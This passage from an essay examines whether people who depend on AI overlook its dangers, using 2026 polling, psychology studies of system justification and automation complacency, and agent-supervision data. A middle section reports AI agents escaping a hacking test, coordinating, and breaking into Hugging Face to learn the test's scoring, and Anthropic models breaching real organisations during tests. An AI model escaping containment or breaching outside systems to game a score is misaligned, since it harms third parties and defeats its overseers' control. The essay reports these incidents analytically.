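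The studies' subject matter is a bigger limitation. The largest group (99 of the 251) dealt with perceptions of AI in general or trust in it, and most of the others covered particular fields or applications such as healthcare, security or self-driving cars. Artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most mental tasks, was almost absent from the empirical studies, which surprised Biały and colleagues a little. They completed their search in March 2025, so they missed the polls of 2026, but up to then researchers had mostly not asked the public about the machines that worried Turing and Wiener.

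The broadest international evidence comes from Gallup, which asked about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026) reports that people most often named economic problems such as living standards, rising prices and low wages. Gallup's press release, *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), lists the leading answers as the economy, work, governance and safety. It mentions technological disruption as something governments face rather than as a leading answer.

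Millions of people could worry about a danger that is not among the four leading answers, and some who answered "work" might fear that AI will take their jobs. Gallup also finished interviewing before most of the events that put AI agents in the headlines. Still, the survey gives no sign that people in other countries were preoccupied with a danger that Americans had overlooked.

### AI ranks low among people's other worries

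Many registered voters consider AI very important to their vote, but most other issues matter to more of them. In October 2026, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported how many registered voters considered each of 16 issues very important to their vote. The economy came first with 84%. AI came eleventh with 44%, one point behind gun policy and one point ahead of the size of the federal government. AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans.

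Voters' priorities for the next Congress were similar. In an AP-NORC poll published before the election, about eight in ten registered voters said lowering the cost of living should be among the highest priorities, about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran, and around four in ten of new laws to regulate AI, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

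These polls prompt people by reading out AI as one item on a list. Gallup instead asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and records whatever they say. In telephone interviews with 1,200 adults on July 1–19, 28% named the government and poor leadership, 12% named immigration, and 11% each named the economy in general and the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Less than 0.5% gave an answer in "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. Earlier in the year, that category had reached 1% in April and been below 0.5% in all other months.

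| How the question was put | AI | Top economic item |
|---|---|---|
| "Very important" to one's vote, from a list (Pew Research Center) | 44% | 84% |
| High priority for Congress, from a list (National Herald) | about 40% | about 80% |
| Most important problem, no list (Gallup) | under 0.5% | 11% |

Voters picked the economy about twice as often as AI when given a list, and named it more than 20 times as often without one.

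Gallup's figure may miss some concern about AI because the poll has no separate category for it. An answer like "AI is taking our jobs" might go under unemployment, which got 1%, or under "other", which got 4% among the non-economic problems. Even if all of those answers were about AI, they would total only around 5%. Gallup also asks about a problem facing the country *today*, so someone who expects machines to escape human control in 2040 could correctly leave that out.

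Nearly every danger scores low on this measure. The environment, pollution and climate change together got 1% in July, although 41% of voters rated environment and climate policy very important on Pew's list. Terrorism also got about 1%. People asked to name one big problem usually pick something that is already bothering them, such as the rent, so AI's low score doesn't have to mean that they are especially blind to the danger from machines.

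### A question about data centres can't measure fear of machines

AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on, were a major factor for over half of voters in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, according to the network exit polls cited in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). AI briefly looked like a leading issue. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reported that about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a "crucial" or "major" factor in the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters.

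The item combines two different subjects. A retired man whose electricity bill has gone up could call AI data centres a major factor in his vote. So could an engineer who thinks that AI systems may escape human control, or a builder who wants a data centre nearby because it would employ him. The total of over half therefore doesn't show how many voters share the engineer's concern.

Other polls suggest that more people share the retired man's view. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac surveyed by phone in mid-March opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. The main reasons they gave were electricity costs, water use and noise. Opposition to a data centre in one's own community suggests concern about local effects such as noise, which is worse for people who live nearby. An AI system that nobody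 could stop would be just as dangerous to people three states away.

Pew asked about AI and data centres separately. Among voters who backed Republican candidates, 34% called AI very important to their vote, but 44% disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby. Among all voters, 61% disliked such leaders and 8% liked them.

CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres in their community. Fear of AI may explain some of that opposition, but months of noise from a nearby data centre may also turn people against AI.

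In the AP Voter Poll, about six in ten voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, and about one-quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote. (The nine in ten for the cost of living isn't comparable with that quarter, because it also counts people who called the cost of living a "major" factor.) At least a third of voters therefore expected AI to do more harm than good but did not treat it as crucial when they voted. Most of the harm they had in mind may well have been economic, but even this broad fear of AI often didn't decide how they voted.

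### Supporting a rule is easier than acting

Most Americans polled about AI policy favor caution. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

How much caution people say they want depends on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it unabated. Quinnipiac offered four choices, including a slowdown, and 30% supported stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most think the country must develop it faster than China.

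None of these polls measures whether people act on their views, since agreeing with a pollster takes only a few seconds. Most of the homeowners who planned a radon test never did one, even though the kit was cheap. Theusch, the truck driver, described the difficulty of acting when he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People can vote, but about four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, so they may not have known whom to vote for.

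Communities across the country protested against data centres, and candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on the issue and won. A data centre has an address, a planning meeting and an effect on electricity bills, which give people something specific to act on. This suggests that inaction on autonomous machines may be due as much to having nothing similar to act on as to a lack of worry.

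### AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026

If people overlook the danger because it seems like fiction, a real case should wake them up. The summer of 2026 supplied some.

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Neither company knew at first what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

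METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. The coffee robot example would lead us to expect roughly this, because the agents were trying to raise their score and another company's security was in the way.

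In another case, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, the Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation, since it did some harm and people contained it. The agents chose and carried out harmful actions without approval, which is what the old claim was about. "Misuse" is a poor description because nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face.

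### Opinion hardly moved

Finding out whether the break-ins changed people's minds requires comparing answers to the same question before and after. Most of the autumn's alarming numbers don't allow that comparison. Quinnipiac's 73%, for example, could be a rise from 60% or a fall from 80%.

Quinnipiac did repeat one useful question, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In mid-March 55% expected more harm, and in September 53% did, a difference smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error. The answers showed no clear change, even though the break-ins, the reports on them and the public warnings from inside the industry all came between the two polls.

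In March, Birnbaum reported that the "more harm" figure had risen 11 points since April 2025. Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points, to 70%. Opinion of AI worsened that year before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack, and fear for jobs may well be the reason.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of adults who think AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. The 3-point rise could be chance, because the difference combines the margins of error of both polls. September's margin was 3 points, and if August's was about the same, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

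The August poll was also taken after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, so it can't show how worried people were before the disclosure. If the rise is real, it may have more to do with events between the polls, including METR's report, the Anthropic resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its own September poll, which is at least consistent with a rise.

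Gallup asks the same open question every month, so in principle it is a good way to test whether the attack changed public concern. But its July interviews ended on the 19th, the day before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, and Pew's June survey was earlier still. Neither Gallup's near-zero figure for technology nor Pew's results can therefore show that the attack left people unconcerned.

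Quinnipiac's line may be flat because people didn't see why a break-in at a company they had never heard of mattered to them. Or they may have taken it seriously and still given the same answer, since a question about day-to-day life makes people think of homework and customer service. And someone who already expected more harm than good in March had no way to register greater alarm in September. It would have been better to ask people in both June and September whether they worry that AI will act on its own to harm them. CBS News asked about that in September, but a single reading can't show a change.

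The clearest public example yet of machines acting against outsiders probably had no large effect on people's overall opinion of AI. These polls could have missed a small effect, or a larger one limited to beliefs about autonomous agents.

### How much of the old claim survives

In 2026, most Americans had heard the warnings. Most told CBS News's pollsters that they worried about AI models acting on their own, and nearly three-quarters told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. Butler's scholar, who thought that people would hardly notice the machines' advance, was wrong about these Americans.

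The mill owner in the same book is a better comparison. He sees the danger and buys the loom anyway, just as many voters thought AI would hurt society but voted based on grocery prices. The numbers are much better evidence that people rank the danger below other concerns and don't act on it than that they are unaware of it. They can't show whether that ranking is a mistake, which depends on how large the danger is, and they come mostly from one country.

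There is less evidence about how likely people think harm from AI is than the headlines suggest. Few people gave an answer that clearly means "likely" when pollsters asked about the end of humanity, though most expected some harm when the question was vague. Pollsters have seldom asked how likely people think it is that an AI system will do serious damage on its own and be hard to stop, which is the more practical question after the events of July.

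National totals also don't separate out people who depend on machines, who are the subject of the claim. A figure for all adults combines a radiologist who reads scans with AI every day and a retired farmer who has never used a chatbot. If dependence makes people less likely to foresee that machines could turn against them, the radiologist should be less worried than the farmer.

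## Do people who rely on AI worry less about it?

Frequent users of AI tend to be less gloomy about it than people who don't use it. The best figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, most of whom answered both. The centre asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years would be positive, negative or evenly balanced. Non-users were people who had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it a few times at most, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

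| Expect AI's effect on the US to be negative | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | 46% | 47% | 34% |
| June–July 2026 | 54% | 40% | 29% |

In the summer, heavy users were evenly split, with 29% negative and 29% positive, while non-users were six times as likely to be negative as positive. The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users is well outside its margin of error of about 10 points. The 12-point gap in the spring was only just outside that margin, and light users were then as negative as non-users. The direction of the gap is therefore more reliable than its size.

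Chapman University found a smaller gap in its annual survey of Americans' fears, which covered 1,221 adults in April 2026. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46% were afraid or very afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it, according to the Greek news site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. If each group contained about 400 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, so chance could explain the whole gap. There is no earlier result to check it against because Chapman had not asked about AI before, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*.

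Anthropic (2026) commissioned a third, much larger survey, in which YouGov questioned nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Anthropic says hands-on experience reduces fear. The comparison alone can't establish that, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it wants more people to try its products.

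The gap over jobs may also depend on how a pollster asks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found almost no gap when it asked about employment generally, with 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expecting AI to be bad for it. When it asked people in the spring about their own jobs and hours, 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users were worried. Among people who work, the difference was still small, at about 42% and 46%. Anthropic's daily users all had jobs, and they may have been reassured that AI had not yet taken them.

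### Heavy users see more benefits, but many of the same dangers

To answer the overall question about AI's effect on the country, people must weigh good against bad. Two people might both rate the harm AI will do at 6 out of 10, but if one rates the benefits at 3 and the other at 8, the first would call AI's effect negative and the second positive. A pollster would count one as a pessimist and the other as an optimist, even though they foresee the same amount of harm.

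Heavy users seem to worry less about AI than non-users partly because they expect more benefits from it. In the summer survey, 44% of heavy users expected AI to improve education, compared with 14% of non-users. In the spring, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected it to help medical research. The two groups were closer on most of the harms.

| Expect AI's effect to be negative on... (June–July 2026) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
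|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Environmental protection | 54% | 47% | 46% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |

In the privacy row, heavy users worry as much as anyone about what happens to their personal information, even though they give these systems the most of it and so have the strongest reason to ignore the risk. That would be hard to explain if using AI made people overlook its dangers in general.

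In the summer, most heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI (63%, compared with 71% of non-users). Most also opposed new data centres in their area (60%, compared with 64%).

However, the 13 areas the centre asked about did not include AI acting on its own against people. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of respondents feared a rogue AI that destroys civilization, but The Decoder breaks down the answers by AI use only for job losses. All three sets of results therefore lack the most direct test of the old claim, a comparison of users' and non-users' fear of autonomous machines.

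### Young adults use AI more and like it less

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the summer that age groups that use AI more tended to be less positive about it. This suggests that using AI isn't the main thing that makes people feel better about it.

| Age | Heavy users | Non-users | Expect a negative effect on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 37% | 15% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 46% | 16% | 42% |
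| 50–64 | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| 65+ | 21% | 34% | 30% |

Adults under 30 are much more likely than those over 65 to use AI heavily, and also much more likely to expect it to do harm. This counts against a simple form of the habit explanation, in which people accept whatever machine they use every day. Young adults may use AI because a teacher or an employer expects it, or because everyone they compete with does.

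The two patterns can both be true. Imagine 100 young people, of whom 60 use AI, and 100 old people, of whom 20 do. Among the young, 40% of users and 70% of non-users are negative about AI. Among the old, 20% of users and 50% of non-users are. Users are 30 points less negative than non-users in both age groups, yet the young are more negative overall (52% to 44%) because both young users and young non-users are 20 points more negative than their older counterparts.

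Among all 200 people, regardless of age, 35% of users and about 57% of non-users are negative. The gap shrinks to 22 points because most users are young, and young people are more negative. Age therefore can't explain why users in the real survey are less negative. It probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

It isn't clear why young adults are so negative. Fear for their own jobs doesn't seem to fully explain it, since in the spring 29% of people under 30 were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. The generations differ more about the environment, which 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm, compared with 35% of those over 65.

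### Four possible reasons for the gap

David Brancaccio, who discussed the Chapman results in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity breeds trust or people who like technology are optimists by nature. Another factor, such as income, may also make people both more likely to use AI and more cheerful about it, or users may be calmer because they know more about what AI can do.

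If using AI makes people worry less about it, giving it to non-users should reduce their worry. A researcher could recruit 1,000 non-users, give a randomly chosen half an AI agent for six months, and compare how much the two groups worry about AI. Without random assignment, the people who accepted the agent would tend to be those who already liked AI.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran a much smaller experiment with this basic design, described in Hedrih (2026), *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. In June 2023 they recruited 402 Americans and randomly assigned one group to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering questions about AI, including whether it would take over the world. The other group went straight to the questions. Hedrih doesn't compare the two groups' answers, so his account doesn't show whether the chat changed people's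 views. Ten minutes is also far too short for anyone to come to depend on a chatbot, so even a clear result would be weak evidence for or against the old claim.

If people use AI because they are calm about it, they should be calm before they start using it. Researchers can test this by following the same people over time to see whether those who were worried in the spring were more likely to avoid AI, or give it up, by the summer.

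Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, while the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Non-users became more negative about AI and both groups of users became less negative, although the overall negative share hardly changed (42% to 39%). This hints that some critics stopped using AI, which could produce these shifts even if nobody changed their mind.

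Much of that shift could also be due to chance, because the groups are small. But 1,241 people answered both surveys, so the centre could check who had stopped using AI and what they had thought of it beforehand. Its published tables give the average change in people's views but don't link it to changes in their use.

A third factor is harder to rule out because there are so many candidates. Age works in the wrong direction to explain the gap, as the figures above show. Party doesn't explain much either, since 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users. Income, education and personality remain possible. Guingrich and Graziano found that lonelier or more neurotic people viewed AI more negatively, according to Hedrih, while sociable people and those familiar with technology viewed it more positively. Anxious people who avoid new gadgets and expect the worst from them would widen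 the gap even if AI had no effect on them. To test this, researchers would need to compare users and non-users who are alike in income, schooling and temperament.

The remaining possibility is that users are calmer because they understand AI better, in which case their calm might be reasonable rather than complacent. Testing this requires a survey that measures use, worry and actual knowledge in the same people.

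### Frequent users may know less about AI

Heavy users hear more about AI than non-users do, but they may still not know how it works. In the summer, 91% of heavy users told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used multiple-choice tests to measure AI literacy, meaning objective knowledge about AI. In one study, 401 people recruited online answered 17 questions and reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly). People who scored higher on the test reported using AI less. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 0.09 points less use, so people with ten more correct answers would on average be almost a full point lower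 on the usage scale. The link remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender, liking for technology and desire for autonomy.

In four surveys, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives questioned at a large European insurance company also said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

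In another study, Tully and colleagues gave 1,000 people the same test and asked about four fears, including that AI "will turn against humans". People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it and also slightly keener on AI products. The researchers found that less knowledgeable people were more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe at it, and they argue that this explains the enthusiasm. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot needs feelings to write a sympathetic letter will be more impressed by the letter than someone who knows it doesn't need them.

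Given these results, knowledge is a poor explanation for why heavy users are calm. If frequent users know less, and people who know less are more afraid, then frequent users should be more worried than everyone else. The studies are correlational, and the journal received the paper in May 2024, before AI had spread so far into ordinary offices, so today's heavy users may be different. The results also show that eagerness and fear can go together, at least on average, so someone can find AI wonderful and choose to use it while suspecting that it will turn against humans.

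### Why needing something could make people trust it

System justification theory treats calm as something people need, rather than as a side effect of using AI or a reason for using it, as in the explanations so far. System justification is the tendency to defend the arrangements one lives under. Jost (2018), in *A quarter century of system justification theory*, writes that he and Mahzarin Banaji proposed the theory to explain why disadvantaged people sometimes accept negative stereotypes of their own group. Psychologists later extended it to political and religious beliefs and to judgments of fairness.

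According to the theory, some situations strengthen this tendency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* lists four: a threat to the system, dependence on it, inability to escape it, and little control over one's own life. A review by Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018) also lists dependence among the conditions likely to make people defend the status quo and prefer not to know about its faults.

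Joan, the bookkeeper whose AI agent prepares payments for four restaurants, could go through the process in four steps.

1. She depends on the agent, because without it she could not do the accounts of all four restaurants.
2. Doubting the agent is unpleasant. If it isn't safe, she has put her clients' money at risk, and fixing that would mean giving up a client.
3. Trust removes the discomfort. She tells herself that the company that made the agent must have tested it, and that somebody in government is presumably keeping an eye on such things.
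4. She avoids bad news. When she sees a headline about an agent that emptied a firm's account, she scrolls past it, because the story could bring back the doubt.

Avoiding the story also keeps Joan ignorant, so the next headline will be no easier to face. In this account, she has a reason not to look at the danger, rather than simply failing to notice it.

Dependence could also make people worry more. A parachutist depends completely on her parachute, so she checks it before every jump. But she knows how to inspect it, and she can refuse to jump. The theory applies best to people who feel that they can't understand what they depend on and can't stop depending on it.

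Some experimental evidence suggests that dependence itself increases trust. When Kay and colleagues (2009) made people feel more dependent on their country or university, those people became more supportive of its funding decisions. *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (Shepherd and Kay, 2012) built on this work and tested most of the steps that Joan went through. It studied trust in government on energy and the economy, and none of its five studies concerned AI or other autonomous machines.

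### Five studies of people who felt out of their depth

In the first study, 48 university students read about two obscure experimental energy sources, plasma toroid fusion and electrodynamic fusion. Half read a plain description and half read one full of jargon. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they trusted Canada's energy authorities to manage these sources.

The students who read the jargon trusted the authorities more, averaging 6.31 against 5.39, though one might expect people to have less faith that officials can handle something very complicated. To compare results across scales, psychologists divide a difference like this by the typical spread of people's answers and call the result *d*. The difference here is 0.92 and the spread is about 1.5, so *d* is 0.61, which falls between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8).

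In the second study, 46 students read either a simple or a complicated account of a biofuel. They also rated how well pictures represented the relationship between government and the public. Compared with students who read the simple account, those who read the complicated one thought that pictures of dependence fitted better (*d* = 0.68). They also trusted the authorities more (*d* = 0.61) and were more willing to let politicians, rather than scientists, make the final decisions (*d* = 0.64). A statistical analysis suggested that the feeling of dependence accounted for part of the extra trust.

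In their third study, Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans how complicated they found the management of energy resources, then told them that the country had either 40 or 240 years of usable oil left. Among those told 40 years, people who found the subject complicated were more likely to prefer not to know how bad the situation was (*d* = 0.62), but complexity made no clear difference among those told 240 years. So people who found the problem hard to understand avoided learning about it when it was urgent, which is when knowing about it would have been most useful.

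In the fourth study, which concerned the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, 197 Americans read a simple or complicated explanation of the economy, said how much the recession affected them, and rated how much they wanted to read various news articles. Among people who read the simple version, those most affected by the recession were the most interested in bad economic news. The complicated version removed that extra interest. Among the people most affected, those who read it avoided negative articles (*d* = 0.34) and vaguely titled ones (*d* = 0.35) more than those who read the simple version. It had no such effect on their interest in good news, which suggests that they were protecting a comforting belief and not just bored by economics.

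In the fifth study, 58 Canadians read the same two kinds of explanation. The complicated version made people list fewer things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing food or shopping at thrift stores (5.1 against 7.2 out of 18, *d* = 0.74). It also made them feel more dependent on the government (*d* = 0.66), trust it more (*d* = 0.75) and be more inclined to avoid economic news (*d* = 0.72). Their answers fitted the proposed order, from helplessness to dependence to trust to avoidance, better than two other orders the researchers tried.

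These are large effects from small samples. If the true effect in the first study were as large as reported, an experiment with 48 people would detect it only about half the time, and two experiments of that size would both detect it a little more than a quarter of the time. Nothing about this is improper, but striking effects in psychology have often shrunk when someone repeated the experiment with more people. Shepherd's doctoral thesis, also called *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, covers seven studies instead of five. The two extra studies are useful, but they are no substitute for a large replication by researchers with no stake in the theory.

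A more specific problem with using these studies to explain inattention to machines is that Shepherd and Kay never changed how much anyone depended on the government. They changed how complicated a subject seemed, or asked people how complicated they found it, and measured feelings of dependence in two of the studies. A confusing text might make people feel both dependent and trusting without one feeling causing the other. The 2009 experiments are better evidence on that point because Kay and colleagues changed the feeling of dependence directly.

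### The theory fits AI users only partly

This theory can apply to AI only if users have someone to trust. Few people seem to trust the companies. In Anthropic's survey, just 15% of Americans trusted them to make the right decisions about building and deploying AI, according to The Decoder. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 29% of heavy users and 15% of non-users said the government had done about the right amount to regulate AI, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. But more than twice as many heavy users said it had done too little, so most of them have not convinced themselves that the authorities are in control.

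Heavy users also show little sign of avoiding the subject, since they say they hear a lot about AI. But they may be hearing mostly about new features and skipping the stories about break-ins. Researchers could test this by repeating the fourth study with AI headlines in place of economic ones.

The theory also starts with people who *feel* ignorant, which is different from being ignorant. Shepherd and Kay point out that people who know very little about a subject often overestimate their knowledge. Some of the keen but less knowledgeable users whom Tully and colleagues studied may therefore feel comfortable with AI. They would have no discomfort about their ignorance to relieve through trust, so if they overlooked a danger, it would be for some other reason.

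The theory might be more accurate for people like Joan, who can't easily stop using AI and don't know how to check it. National surveys don't distinguish this group.

### Use is not dependence

A survey of AI use would count both Joan and someone who asks a chatbot for recipe ideas every evening as heavy users, but might count the hospital patient whose scans are read by an AI system as a non-user. If dependence makes people overlook a danger, comparing users with non-users could understate the effect, because both groups include dependent people. The comparison could also show a difference in worry even if dependence had no effect, because people who dislike AI avoid it.

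Anthropic's survey has one question about dependence, which asked people whether they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow. The Decoder breaks down the answers by whether respondents feared that AI would make people lose the ability to think for themselves. About one in five of the 56% who had this fear said they would struggle, compared with roughly a third of the 44% who didn't.

Those figures allow a rough comparison between people who depend on AI and people who don't. In a group of 100, about 11 would struggle without AI and fear losing the ability to think for themselves, and about 15 would struggle but not have that fear. So just over four in ten of the dependent people have the fear, compared with about six in ten of the others.

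This fits the old claim, but caution could produce the same numbers. A teacher who fears that AI will weaken her thinking may use it only on Fridays, so she would have little trouble if it disappeared. Her worry would have prevented her dependence, which is the reverse of the old claim. The fear in question is also about AI's effect on people's minds, not about what a machine might do on its own.

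A better test would be to ask the same people, several times over a few years, what they would lose without AI and how likely they think it is that an AI system will act against people and be hard to stop. If the claim is right, we would expect Joan to have thought this less likely after she took on the fourth restaurant.

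## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

When Joan, the bookkeeper, turned off her agent's payment approvals in June, she had approved about 3,000 payments without finding a mistake, and she had other work to do. She may not have needed a comforting belief as well. Operators check an automated system less when it has been reliable, a measured tendency called automation complacency. It is the most testable form of the habit explanation, because researchers can plant failures in a machine and count how many of them people miss.

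When a machine keeps working, the person using it usually comes to trust it and turns her attention to tasks that seem to need it more. She is then looking elsewhere when the machine fails. This shift in attention is hard to tell apart from good sense, because watching a working machine can mean neglecting other work, as when a cook watches the oven for an hour and burns the soup.

### People missed most failures of a steady machine

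*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which a total of 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, which involved 24 of the 40 people.

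The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a needle drifted from its normal position. The software usually detected this, switched on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key.

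For one group, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block: 14 of 16 (87.5%) for half the group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

The two groups' detection rates were similar at first but differed widely after about 20 minutes. The group with variable software averaged 82% and the group with steady software 33%, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the gauge software off without warning, so people had to catch every fault themselves. The group used to steady software improved but never caught up with the other.

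Both groups did about equally well at steering and managing fuel, so the variable group's extra watching did not measurably hurt its performance on those tasks. This makes it harder to defend the steady group's neglect as a sensible use of limited attention.

Within the steady group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose software missed seven faults in every 16 were about as inattentive as people whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that people form an early opinion of a machine whose reliability never changes, then stop revising that opinion. But the subgroups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) later found that people monitored a system less well when it was more reliable.

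In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught the failures very efficiently, whether the software was steady or variable. So reliability alone did not make them inattentive; they also needed something else to do. (In the first experiment the researchers had also told people to focus on steering and fuel, so part of the neglect may have been obedience.)

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found the same pattern across many studies, with complacency appearing when several tasks competed for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or fail to act because the computer gave no warning. Some participants followed wrong advice even after looking at information that contradicted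 it, so making people look at a screen does not guarantee that they will take in what it shows.

### Joshua Brown knew that his car could not drive itself

On May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of features that steer within a lane and control speed while the driver supervises. It was the first fatal crash involving Autopilot.

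The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip from the car's data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime. Brown last touched the controls 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, to raise his speed. Neither he nor the car braked.

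Brown was hardly naive about machines, as he had been a bomb disposal technician in the US Navy and ran a technology company. *Humans, Intelligent Technology, and Their Interface* (White, 2017), a master's thesis by a close friend of his, quotes his family as saying that he repeatedly told viewers of his videos about the car that it was not autonomous and that the driver had to pay attention. It also describes posts that showed his growing comfort with Autopilot. His friend and family may remember his warnings more readily than his lapses, but the combination is believable because the people in the flight simulation also knew that their software made mistakes.

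The NTSB said the probable causes were the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation", but its investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. The 25 seconds are also weaker evidence of inattention than they seem, because a driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap or read with a hand on the wheel. The board itself called steering-wheel sensors a poor way to measure attention. Brown's failure to react to the trailer is stronger evidence, since it was ahead of him for about ten seconds, by White's account of the board's findings.

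The board also blamed the design, which allowed drivers to stop watching the road for long periods. Brown could go almost six minutes without touching the wheel, and he could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not intended it. He could also reset the warnings by briefly touching the wheel. That September, Tesla changed the software to warn drivers sooner. After three ignored warnings, the new version switched off automatic steering for an hour, or until the driver restarted the car.

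### Experienced users of AI agents approve less and interrupt more

A driver supervises one car in real time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of small actions while its user is away. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best field data on how people supervise agents. It covers the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically.

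| Claude Code users | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

(A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. The first row compares people with fewer than 50 sessions with those who have reached about 750. For interruptions, the less experienced users had about 10 sessions.)

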